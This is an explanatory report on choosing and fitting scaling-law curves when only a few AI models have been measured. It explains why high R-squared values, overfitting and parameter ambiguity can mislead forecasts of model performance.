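# Choosing among scaling laws when only a few models have been measured

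## Scaling laws and the few models behind them

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI system's performance to the size of the model and the amount of computation and data used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training. They train some small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to predict how well a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it. Forecasters use a similar method to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in a few years. Both rely on the part of the curve beyond the largest measured model, where its shape depends heavily on the type of equation they chose.

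The current practice is less than ten years old. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) put data and model size into a single equation, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted new curves to more than 400 models and gave different advice on how to allocate training compute.

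### What goes in and what comes out

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, the values inside the network that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the network processes during training. Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training.

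Running one token through the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Kaplan and colleagues add these to get the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule is only approximate. For Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10^23.

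The usual measure of the result is the loss, L, which is the model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these errors over many tokens, in units called nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, for the right token. A loss of zero would require complete certainty about every next token, which real text doesn't allow. Some loss therefore remains however large the model is, and this remainder is the floor, E.

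Loss is a poor measure of how useful a model is, so people also fit curves to other scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and accuracy on it runs from the guessing rate (25% with four options) to 100%. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale with no fixed maximum. Which curves make sense depends largely on whether the score has a maximum.

### Why the points are few

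Every point on a scaling plot is a trained model, and a fair point needs its own training run. A developer can save snapshots during one long run, but these are poor substitutes because of how the learning rate changes. The learning rate is the size of the correction that training makes at each step, and it normally shrinks over the run on a schedule fixed in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues got the lowest final loss when the length of the schedule roughly matched the number of training tokens. A snapshot from partway through a longer schedule has a higher loss than a model scheduled to stop there, so it overstates the loss at that amount of data.

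Training runs take a lot of computing time. Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, to collect their data. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure scaling curves for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. The largest single run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Testing the model every 100 steps gave many points per run, but points from the same run all share whatever was peculiar to that run. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that at the largest scales it is typically feasible to train a model only once, so data are scarcest closest to the scale being forecast.

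*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Many didn't report how many points went into each fit. Those that did used from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

Outsiders who rely on released models are worse off. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that public model families typically come in three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions. Llama 2, for example, has three: 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Adding models from other families gives more points, but families differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into performance, so the extra points don't lie on the same curve.

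### The candidate curves

A functional form is a type of equation, such as a straight line, before anyone has estimated the numbers in it. Those numbers are called parameters, as are the billions of numbers in a language model. In this report, "adjustable parameters" means those of the scaling curve, which has between two and about five. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) lists fourteen forms that researchers have fitted to error as training data grows. Disputes over AI scaling mostly involve six forms.

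In the table, "log-linear axes" have a logarithmic scale for C and an ordinary linear scale for the score, while "log-log axes" have a logarithmic scale for both. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

| Form | Equation | Adjustable parameters | Linear axes | Log-linear axes | Log-log axes | At very large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | L = a − b·C | 2 | straight line | level, then a plunge | level, then a steeper plunge | passes zero and keeps falling |
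| Log-linear | L = a − b·log C | 2 | steep, then ever flatter | straight line | bends downward | passes zero eventually |
| Power law | L = A·C^(−α) | 2 | steep, then ever flatter | flattens gradually | straight line, slope −α | approaches zero |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A·C^(−α) | 3 | steep, then flat near E | flattens towards E | falls, then levels off at E | approaches E |
| Two-input law | L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) | 5 | like a power law with a floor, if N and D grow in balance | the same | the same | approaches E, if N and D both grow |
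| Sigmoid (rising score S) | S = S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k) | 3 or 4 | climb, then a long plateau | S-shape | level, climb, level | approaches the ceiling S₁ |

A small invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose two models, trained with 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, have losses of 3.0 and 2.7. Any form with two adjustable parameters can pass exactly through two points. The three-parameter form can too, once somebody has fixed the floor, say at 1.7. The curves then continue like this:

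| Curve through both points | Loss at 10^22 FLOP | Loss at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.30 | about −3,300 |
| Log-linear | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| Power law | 2.43 | 1.77 |
| Power law with a floor of 1.7 | 2.47 | 2.05 |

The linear form can be ruled out immediately because it predicts negative losses, which are impossible. The log-linear form has a milder version of this problem, since its predicted loss falls by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches zero at 10^30 FLOP. Viering and Loog call the logarithmic form suspect because a curve without a limit must eventually diverge from any score that has one. This objection doesn't apply to a capability index, though. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point to an index that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, although its component benchmarks follow S-shaped curves. The same underlying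 ability can therefore require a log-linear form on one scale and a sigmoid on another.

The power law reduces the loss by a fixed percentage for each tenfold increase, rather than by a fixed amount. In the example, that percentage is 10%, which corresponds to an exponent α of about 0.046. With a similar exponent, α = 0.05, and no floor, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. With a floor, the exponent describes only the part of the loss above it, and that part can shrink much faster. Using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving that part takes roughly 90 times the compute.

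The sign of a scaling exponent depends on how a paper writes the law. Kaplan and colleagues, like most later work on language models, put the minus sign in the formula, L ∝ C^(−α), so loss falls with scale if the fitted α is positive and rises if it is negative. Hestness and colleagues leave the minus sign out of the formula and report exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, which Kaplan and colleagues would write as 0.07 to 0.35. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) also leaves it out, so its exponents have to be negative for loss to fall.

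In the two-input law, Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The term A·N^(−α) is then the penalty for limited model size, and B·D^(−β) is the penalty for limited training. If only D grows, the loss approaches E + A·N^(−α) rather than E, because the model's size still limits it.

When a developer splits each compute budget between N and D to minimize loss, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the law makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the five-parameter law in N and D becomes a three-parameter power law in C with a floor. If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent for compute is half that, 0.15, because each tenfold increase in compute is divided between growth in N and growth in D. The five-parameter law is popular more because it is convenient than because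 theory supports it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

The sigmoid suits scores that have a minimum and a maximum. S₀ is the starting or chance-level score, S₁ is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between S₀ and S₁, and k sets the steepness. Sometimes S₀ is known beforehand, which leaves one fewer parameter to fit. For example, *Universal scaling law* (2026) fixes it at 0.25 for the benchmark HellaSwag. Khatri and colleagues chose a sigmoid for the share of problems solved because it gave them more stable fits than a power law.

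Part of a sigmoid can look like a different function. Near its midpoint, C_mid, the curve is close to a straight line on log-linear axes. Far beyond C_mid, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to (C_mid/C)^k, which is a power law. For loss, a plain power law covers only the middle of the curve. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) describes an opening stretch where the model does no better than guessing, then a power-law stretch, and then a plateau at the floor.

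### Fitting a curve

Fitting a chosen form means finding the parameter values that bring its curve closest to the measured points. A residual is the difference between a measured score and the curve's value at the same scale. Least squares, the standard method, picks the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling, and it makes one large residual count for more than several small ones. R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for, is calculated from the same sum.

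A power law is simpler to fit because taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, log L = log A − α·log C, and the best straight line has an exact formula. The residuals are then differences between logarithms, which amount to percentage errors, so a miss of 0.03 on a loss of 3 counts the same as a miss of 0.01 on a loss of 1. As Viering and Loog point out, the line that minimizes percentage errors isn't in general the curve that minimizes errors on the original scale. The two can differ noticeably when scores span a wide range.

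The shortcut fails when the loss has a floor, E, because only L − E gives a straight line on log-log axes and E is one of the unknowns. A computer then has to search for the best combination of values, and an error in one value causes errors in the others. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an error in the floor can distort the exponent. In the invented example, the same two losses give α ≈ 0.046 with no floor and α ≈ 0.114 with a floor of 1.7.

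To fit their five-parameter law, Hoffmann and colleagues worked with logarithms and replaced squared residuals with the Huber loss, which grows only in proportion to the error once the error exceeds about 0.1%. This keeps one bad run from pulling the whole curve towards itself. The search for the best fit can get stuck at a combination of parameters that beats its neighbours without being the best overall, so they started it from many places and kept the best result. Their grid, as described in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), works out to 4,500 starting points, which is a lot for a dataset that, by that paper's account, often has only a few dozen points.

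Interpolation estimates a score between measured scales, where points on both sides constrain the fitted curve. Extrapolation estimates a score beyond those scales, where only the curve's form constrains it. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried both on an image dataset and a text dataset. Their average relative error was under 2% when the fit covered all scales, and under 5% when they predicted large runs from models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. That is a good result for a moderate extrapolation, but Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many factors of ten one may extrapolate.

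### Choosing before the data can

Suppose we add a third model to the invented example, trained with 10^22 FLOP and with a loss of 2.45. This rules out the linear form. The log-linear curve misses by 0.05, which counts against it somewhat. The power law misses by 0.02 in one direction and the version with a floor misses by 0.02 in the other, so the new point doesn't favor either, although their forecasts for 10^25 FLOP differ by 0.28. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would easily show which forecast is better, but it would take a thousand times as much compute as the third model, and we fitted a curve in order to predict the loss without that training run.

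So the forecaster has to choose a form on grounds other than the fit. Rosenfeld and colleagues listed conditions that any acceptable curve must meet, such as starting at the level of random guessing, never getting worse with more data or a larger model, and leveling off above zero. They noted that many families of curves meet these conditions, and proposed a simple one without claiming it was the true one. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws with no floor and saw no departure from them at the upper end of their data, but still wrote that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

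## Why a high R-squared says little about a curve through few points

Papers on scaling often offer a close fit, usually measured by R-squared, as evidence for their curve. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (Ivgi, Carmon and Berant, 2022), for example, reports an R-squared above 0.99 for each of its power-law fits to groups of five and eight small language models. But curves of the wrong form can score nearly as high on the same points, because R-squared compares a curve with a very weak baseline.

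### The rival is a flat line

The formula is

R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

R-squared is 1 − RSS/TSS, where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals (the differences between the scores and the curve's predictions) and TSS is what RSS would be for a flat line at the average score. A curve through every point has an R-squared of 1, and a curve that fits only as well as the flat line has an R-squared of 0. A least-squares line can't have a negative R-squared on the points it was fitted to, because the fit minimizes RSS over all lines, including the flat one, but it can have one on other points.

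A high R-squared means that the curve fits much better than a flat line, but nobody in a dispute over scaling is defending the flat line. Carnegie Mellon University's *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015), a set of lecture notes on regression, simulates data from a parabola that falls and then rises. The plot clearly shows that a straight line is wrong, yet the line gets an R-squared of 0.745. The standard significance test also rejects the flat line, with a p-value no higher than about 10^(−35) in ten thousand repetitions. These results show that a sloped line fits much better than a flat one, but they don't show whether the true curve is a line.

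Adding an adjustable parameter never lowers R-squared on the fitted points, so statisticians also use a version with a correction:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of predictors, the inputs the regression uses to predict the score. The log-linear form has one predictor, the logarithm of compute, plus a constant.

### How high R-squared gets by chance

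If five models' losses are regressed on the number of letters in each model's name, the R-squared will be above zero even though the two are unrelated, because some slope will always fit the noise in five points better than a flat line. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves that when a linear regression has n data points, normally distributed noise and k predictors unrelated to the outcome, its expected R-squared is k/(n − 1). For five points, this is 0.25 with one predictor and 0.75 with three. With four it is exactly 1, since a constant and four predictors can reproduce any five numbers.

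These are averages, and individual results vary a lot around them. Soch also gives the full distribution, a beta distribution, which can be used to calculate the chance of a high R-squared. With three irrelevant predictors and five points, R-squared exceeds 0.9 about 40% of the time. With one irrelevant predictor, it does so about 1.4% of the time for five points, 5% for four points and 20% for three points, the number of model sizes in the Llama 2 family.

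Adjusted R-squared corrects the average, which becomes 0 for irrelevant predictors however many predictors and points there are, but not the spread. With three irrelevant predictors and five points, it exceeds 0.9 about one time in five.

Scaling curves usually have compute as their only input, so chance alone is a poor explanation for a high R-squared. With five points and one irrelevant predictor, R-squared would exceed 0.96 about once in 300 tries. A value that high is therefore good evidence that loss depends on compute, but the people fitting these curves already believed that. A floor or a free exponent lets the curve fit more of the noise, much as an extra predictor would, though Soch's formula covers only linear regression.

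### Why almost any steady trend fits a line

Larger models nearly always get better (here, lower) scores, and this alone guarantees a fairly high R-squared. If five scores, equally spaced along the horizontal axis, never rise, the best straight line through them has an R-squared of at least 0.5. The minimum occurs when the whole drop comes at one end and the other four scores are identical. Smoother series have a much higher R-squared, as these invented ones show.

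| Five scores at equal steps | Shape | R-squared of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | one drop, then nothing | 0.50 |
| 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | halves at each step | 0.87 |
| 16, 9, 4, 1, 0 | parabola | 0.92 |
| 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 | S-curve | 0.98 |

The S-curve comes out best. A percentage score has to level off before 100, and the line would pass 100 at the next step.

R-squared also depends on how wide a range of compute the models cover. Suppose loss falls by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in compute, individual runs scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a developer trains one model at each power of ten. By the formula in the Carnegie Mellon University notes, R-squared will be around 0.73 for three models, 0.89 for five and 0.96 for nine. It rises because the total variation in loss grows, even though the points are no closer to the line.

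R-squared can be a misleading guide to forecasts. Ivgi and colleagues trained their small models further on nine language tasks, then fitted a power law to eight sizes on each task to predict the score of a model with 85 million parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the power law had its lowest R-squared of the nine tasks, 0.749, yet its forecast missed by only 0.9%. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension task, R-squared was 0.998 and the forecast missed by 1.4%. Model size made little difference on BoolQ, so the curve had little variation to account for, and a forecast of little change was nearly right.

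High R-squared values are also so common that they hardly help distinguish one candidate law from another. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) reports fits for four model families on a legal dataset, using the ordinary loss and five measures based on whether the right token ranks among a model's top guesses. Of the 24 R-squared values, 22 are above 0.96, even though the slopes differ by a factor of almost four.

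### Loss and log loss are different yardsticks

A forecaster usually fits the log-linear form to the loss itself and the power law to the logarithm of the loss. Picking the form with the higher R-squared is then unreliable, because one R-squared is a share of the variation in the loss and the other is a share of the variation in its logarithm.

Suppose three hypothetical models make 100, 10 and 1 mistakes on a test. One curve predicts 100, 10 and 2, missing the best model by a factor of two. Another predicts 50, 10 and 1, missing the worst model by the same factor. If R-squared is computed on the logarithms of the counts, it is 0.95 for both curves, because an error of a factor of two is the same size anywhere on a log scale. If it is computed on the raw counts, it is 0.9998 for the first curve and 0.58 for the second.

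The choice of scale also affects the fit itself, as Viering and Loog warned. Deserno (2004), in *Some notes on fitting data*, generated points from y = 2x³ with noise proportional to y. When he fitted a power law directly, the few largest values dominated the squared errors, and the curve was visibly wrong over most of the range. Fitting a line to the logarithms gave an exponent of 2.87, close to the true 3. Taking logarithms suited this example because the noise was proportional to y. With noise of constant size, it would give too much weight to the smallest values.

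The Carnegie Mellon University notes call comparisons of R-squared across such transformations meaningless. An easy remedy is to convert the power law's predictions back into losses and calculate both R-squared values on that scale. The two values are then comparable, though the power law is still at a slight disadvantage because its fit minimized a different error.

### Five points from a known law

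In real data nobody knows the true curve, so it helps to construct a case where we do. Let the true law be

L = 1.7 + 1.3·C^(−0.15)

where C is compute in multiples of the smallest model's. The floor is 1.7. Five models, at C = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, have losses of 3.00, 2.62, 2.35, 2.16 and 2.03. There is no noise at all, which is far better than any real scaling study can hope for. Three forms, fitted by least squares, give this:

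| Form | Fitted curve | R-squared | Loss at C = 10^6 | Loss at C = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 2.91 − 0.241·log₁₀ C | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.51 |
| Power law, no floor | 2.93·C^(−0.042) | 0.98 (in logs) | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| Power law with a floor | 1.7 + 1.3·C^(−0.15) | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.74 |

The second value is still 0.98 when calculated on the losses. Most readers would accept the R-squared of either wrong form without question. Yet at only a hundred times the size of the largest model, both forms predict losses below the floor, lower than any model can reach. At a million times its size, the log-linear forecast is less than a third of the true loss. The power law also gives an exponent of 0.042 instead of 0.15, because a curve without a floor needs a small exponent to flatten.

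R-squared adds up the misses and discards their order, and here the order gives the wrong forms away. These are the residuals, the true loss minus the fitted one:

| C | Log-linear | Power law, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.087 | +0.072 |
| 10 | −0.052 | −0.035 |
| 100 | −0.080 | −0.056 |
| 1,000 | −0.030 | −0.023 |
| 10,000 | +0.076 | +0.046 |

The residuals in each column start positive, fall below zero in the middle and end positive, because the data bend more than the curve does. Random errors would not tend to form this U-shape. The last residual matters most for forecasting. It is positive, so the fitted curve is already too optimistic at the largest model. The curve is also steeper there than the true one, so the gap will grow.

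Anyone who plots these residuals will reject both wrong forms, but random error makes this harder with real models. Suppose each loss also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, or about 0.05 on a loss of 2.5. The usual check for a bend adds a squared term to the straight line on log-log axes and tests whether the term's coefficient differs from zero. At the 5% significance level, this test would detect the bend in only about a quarter of such datasets. With errors of 1%, it would detect the bend in a little under two thirds. R-squared would barely change, staying near 0.97 on average even with the larger errors.

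With only three models, the residuals don't help distinguish noise from a real bend. In both cases, a least-squares line through three equally spaced points always leaves a residual of one sign in the middle and residuals of the opposite sign, exactly half as large, at both ends.

In a real parallel with many more points, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two equations to 117 measurements of models trained on program code. The law that Hoffmann and colleagues used, with five constants, missed by 1.03% on average and had a loss floor of about 0.22. Farseer, with nine constants, missed by 0.82% and had a floor of zero. The paper takes the zero floor as a hint that performance may have no ceiling. That evidence is weak, because the average errors differ by only a fifth of a percentage point and the better fit had four more constants. With unlimited data, the first equation gives a model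 with a billion parameters a loss of 0.24, and the second gives 0.23. For a trillion parameters, they give 0.22 and 0.01.

R-squared is also a poor way to choose the form of a curve when there are more points. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, simulated S-curves from laboratory measurements, with 26 points each. They drew 2,000 datasets at each of six noise levels from one known equation, then fitted nine S-shaped equations to each dataset. Even the worst of the nine had an average adjusted R-squared above 0.99 at every noise level, and the true equation's advantage often appeared only in the fourth decimal place. At the three noise levels they examined in detail, the true equation had the highest adjusted R-squared in 35% to 48% of datasets. AICc and BIC, two scores that penalize extra parameters more heavily, identified it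 in more than 80% of datasets at the lower two of those levels and in about half at the highest.

### Straight lines on log-log paper

Researchers in other sciences learned earlier, mostly from their own mistakes, that a high R-squared is weak evidence that a curve is the right one. A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, and for a long time researchers also inferred a power law from a straight line. The habit goes back at least to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) credits Alfred Lotka, who studied how many papers scientists publish, with helping to establish R-squared on a log-log plot as the standard test.

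In the best-known criticism, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on log-log axes. They conclude that a straight line on these axes is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. A low R-squared would be evidence against a power law, but they point out that R-squared is rarely low whatever the true distribution, so checking it almost never reveals that a power-law claim is false.

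They then re-examined 24 datasets that people had proposed as power laws, from city populations to solar flares. They gave their top rating only to word frequency, where a power law fitted well and none of the alternatives they tried was plausible. In ten others, a power law fitted well but so did other forms. Ten more needed a cut-off at the high end, and three were probably not power laws.

Clauset and colleagues' complaint about R-squared also applies to scaling laws, because several smooth curves look alike over a limited range. Some of their other complaints don't apply, because they were writing about distributions, which describe how often values of each size occur, whereas a scaling law describes how one quantity changes with another. For instance, they show that fitting a line to a log-log histogram can give a badly wrong exponent, but this is partly because of how small counts behave,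 and losses aren't counts.

*Power-law Ansatz in Complex Systems* (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2015) shows that a sum of two power laws can look like a single one. The crackles of a crumpling sheet roughly follow a power law in loudness, with an exponent that depends on the material. The researchers crumpled two different sheets separately and pooled the recordings, so they knew that the true curve was a sum of two power laws. The pooled data were nearly straight on log-log axes, and colleagues congratulated the researchers on discovering a new law. For paper and aluminium foil, the separate exponents were 1.68 and 1.22, while a single power law fitted to the pooled data gave 1.44, with a smaller apparent margin of error than either correct exponent. The two-input law for language models is also a sum of two power laws, plus a floor, so a single straight line through its losses is suspect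 for the same reason.

There is no universal threshold for how much range is enough to trust a fit. Sethna (2022), in *Power laws in physics*, describes simulations of avalanches in a magnet where part of the range gave a "rather good — but incorrect — power-law fit". Finding the right exponent took more than four factors of ten in avalanche size, and confirming it took a simulation of a billion sites. Sethna notes that new results in the field may rest on only one or two factors of ten. The five models above already span four factors of ten in compute.

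### What R-squared can do

The Carnegie Mellon University lecturer reports having "never found a situation where [R-squared] helped at all". That is a little harsh for scaling work. R-squared fairly compares curves fitted to the same scores on the same scale, although, as the notes point out, the average squared error gives the same ranking. A low R-squared can also signal problems in the data. When Ivgi and colleagues reused a large model's training settings for all sizes instead of tuning each one, R-squared on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 0.998 to 0.83.

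Individual residuals are useful for the same purpose. Some of their runs had stopped with a higher loss than the curve predicted, and further training brought the loss down to the predicted value. This is a sensible way to catch faulty runs, but if researchers look for faults only in the runs that miss the curve, their data will end up agreeing with whichever curve they fitted first.

Their results also contain the best case for taking R-squared seriously. On the four tasks where it was above 0.95, the forecasts for the 85-million-parameter model missed by at most 2.6%. On the other five, they missed by 0.9% to 17.5%. So within one careful study that used the same form and sizes throughout, a high R-squared went with usable forecasts about ten times beyond the fitted models. This doesn't show that the power law was the right form, or that the forecasts would hold a thousand times beyond those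 models.

R-squared is much more informative when computed on held-out models, because extra parameters don't automatically raise it on models that weren't used in the fit. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, compared two ways of choosing which models to train. One used twelve fixed ratios of training tokens to parameters, and the other used a full grid of ten model sizes and twelve amounts of data. Across several laws and text collections, the fixed-ratio fits had a higher average R-squared on the runs they were fitted to, 0.985 against 0.953 for the grid fits. But on a shared set of held-out runs, the fixed-ratio fits averaged 0.837 and the grid fits 0.932. In one case, a curve fitted to a single ratio had an average held-out R-squared of −1.35, much worse than guessing the average held-out loss.

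Only the second pair of numbers is a fair comparison, since the numbers in the first pair came from different runs. However, the models were tiny, with at most 77 million parameters, and when Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten public collections of runs, each design won about half the time. The grid may therefore not be better in general, but the reversal shows that the first pair was a poor guide to the second.

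R-squared on held-out models still depends on the spread of their scores. In the constructed example, take three further models at C = 10^5, 10^6 and 10^7. R-squared falls from 0.96 on the fitted points to about −81 on these three for the log-linear curve, and from 0.98 to −27 for the power law without a floor. Both forecasts are bad, but R-squared exaggerates how bad, because the true losses of the three models are so close together, between 1.93 and 1.82, that guessing their average is very hard to beat. Percentage errors are easier to interpret here. They range from 11% to 32% for the log-linear curve and from 7% to 19% for the power law. They also work when a developer has held out just one large model, in which case R-squared is undefined because a single score has no variation to divide by.

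## Overfitting, and curves the data cannot tell apart

A curve can fit a handful of models closely and still forecast badly for two reasons that people often confuse. One is overfitting, where a flexible curve follows the random errors in the measured points. The other is non-identification, where many parameter settings of a sensible form fit the points about equally well and the fitting program reports only one of them. Extra parameters tend to make both problems worse, but the remedies differ.

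### A curve with as many parameters as points

We can fit polynomials in log C to the losses of the five models in the constructed example above, whose true law is L = 1.7 + 1.3·C^(−0.15). A straight line has two parameters and each further power of log C adds one, so a quartic has five and passes exactly through any five losses. Without noise, the quartic forecasts well, giving 1.88 at C = 10^6, where the true loss is 1.86.

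Suppose the loss of the model at C = 1,000 is 0.03 too high, an error of a little over 1%. The quartic still passes through every point, but its forecast drops to 0.68. If the loss is 0.03 too low instead, the forecast is 3.08, which is higher than the smallest model's loss. The straight line's forecast moves by less than 0.02 in either case.

The standard way to describe this is the bias-variance trade-off:

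expected squared error = bias² + variance

Imagine repeating the whole experiment many times with fresh random errors. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the true loss, and variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their average. If every loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the forecasts for C = 10^6 behave like this:

| Curve in log C | Adjustable parameters | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
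|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | −0.39 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Parabola | 3 | +0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Cubic | 4 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Quartic | 5 | +0.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The straight line is not flexible enough and the quartic is far too flexible, so the best compromise lies between them. The form of the curve also matters, not just the number of parameters. A power law with a floor has three parameters, like the parabola, but its typical error would be only about 0.06 because it is the true form here.

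We can detect overfitting here from how closely the curve fits the points. The quartic passes exactly through all five losses, although each contains a random error, so it must have fit the errors along with the trend. The same check doesn't reveal non-identification, because each of the rival curves misses the points by about as much as we would expect from random error.

### A higher floor with a larger exponent

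In the same example, the loss falls from 3.00 for the smallest model to 2.03 for the largest. If the floor is 1.7, the part of the loss above it falls from 1.30 to 0.33, which is a factor of four. If the floor is 1.9, that part falls from 1.10 to 0.13, a factor of more than eight, over the same range of compute. A higher floor therefore needs a larger exponent, and the two changes nearly cancel over the measured range. These four curves all pass close to the five models:

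| Floor E | A | Exponent α | Largest miss on the five models | Loss at C = 10^6 | Loss at C = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.773 | 0.088 | 0.04 | 1.73 | 1.43 |
| 1.5 | 1.487 | 0.117 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 1.7 (true) | 1.300 | 0.150 | 0 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| 1.9 | 1.115 | 0.206 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.91 |

Every curve comes within about 2% of every loss. But to reach a loss of 1.9, a developer would need about 4 times the largest model's compute according to the first curve and 26 times according to the true one. The last curve never reaches 1.9, however much compute is used. The curves are so flat at this scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

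Penalizing extra parameters doesn't help choose among the four curves, because each has three. AICc and BIC would rank them by fit alone, and noise could easily put the wrong one first. Losses from larger models would distinguish the curves, as would outside knowledge of the loss floor.

The parameters are also less certain than the nearby forecasts. With random errors of 0.03 in each loss, the standard error is about 0.15 for the fitted floor and about 0.06 for the forecast at C = 10^6. Farther out, the forecast depends increasingly on the floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the contribution of an error in the exponent to forecast uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance beyond the measured models.

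A similar trade-off links the exponent to the constant in front of it. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted the two-input law, L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), to many published model families. They found that A rises almost linearly with α, and that three combinations of the five fitted parameters account for 99.49% of their variation. This may be partly because A is the size penalty for a model with a single parameter, millions of times smaller than any model in the data, so a slightly steeper curve extended that far back gives a much larger A. If N and D rise together across the models, the size and data penalties also become hard to tell apart.

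### *Ambiguous Fits*

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much this ambiguity matters on real data. They examined Hoffmann and colleagues' search from many starting points, the standard procedure for fitting the two-input law. The search's output doesn't show how far the chosen curve's error is from the lowest possible, or whether a very different curve would have fitted almost as well. They call the second problem the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman.

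Their alternative is branch and bound, a search method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. It works as follows.

1. Set a lowest and highest allowed value for each parameter. Together these ranges form a box that contains every curve under consideration.
2. Rewrite the law so that raising any parameter can only raise the predicted losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei do this by replacing A with the penalty at the smallest measured scale, and α with e^(−α). The box's lowest corner then gives the lowest prediction for each model, and its highest corner gives the highest.
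3. Compare each measured loss with that interval. Suppose the floor is between 1.5 and 1.6 and the penalty for the smallest model is between 1.1 and 1.2. Every curve in this box predicts a loss between 2.6 and 2.8 for that model. If the measured loss is 3.0, they all miss it by at least 0.2.
4. Combine these unavoidable misses into a lower limit on the fitting error of any curve in the box. Discard the box if this limit is worse than the error of the best curve found so far.
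5. Split the most promising remaining box in half and repeat. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best curve by more than a chosen tolerance.

The final curve comes with a proof that it is within the tolerance of the best possible fit in the original box. A variant finds the range of forecasts. To find the top of the range, it examines the boxes with the highest forecasts first, discards those that fit too poorly, and stops at the first box in which every curve fits well enough. To find the bottom, it does the same but starts with the lowest forecasts.

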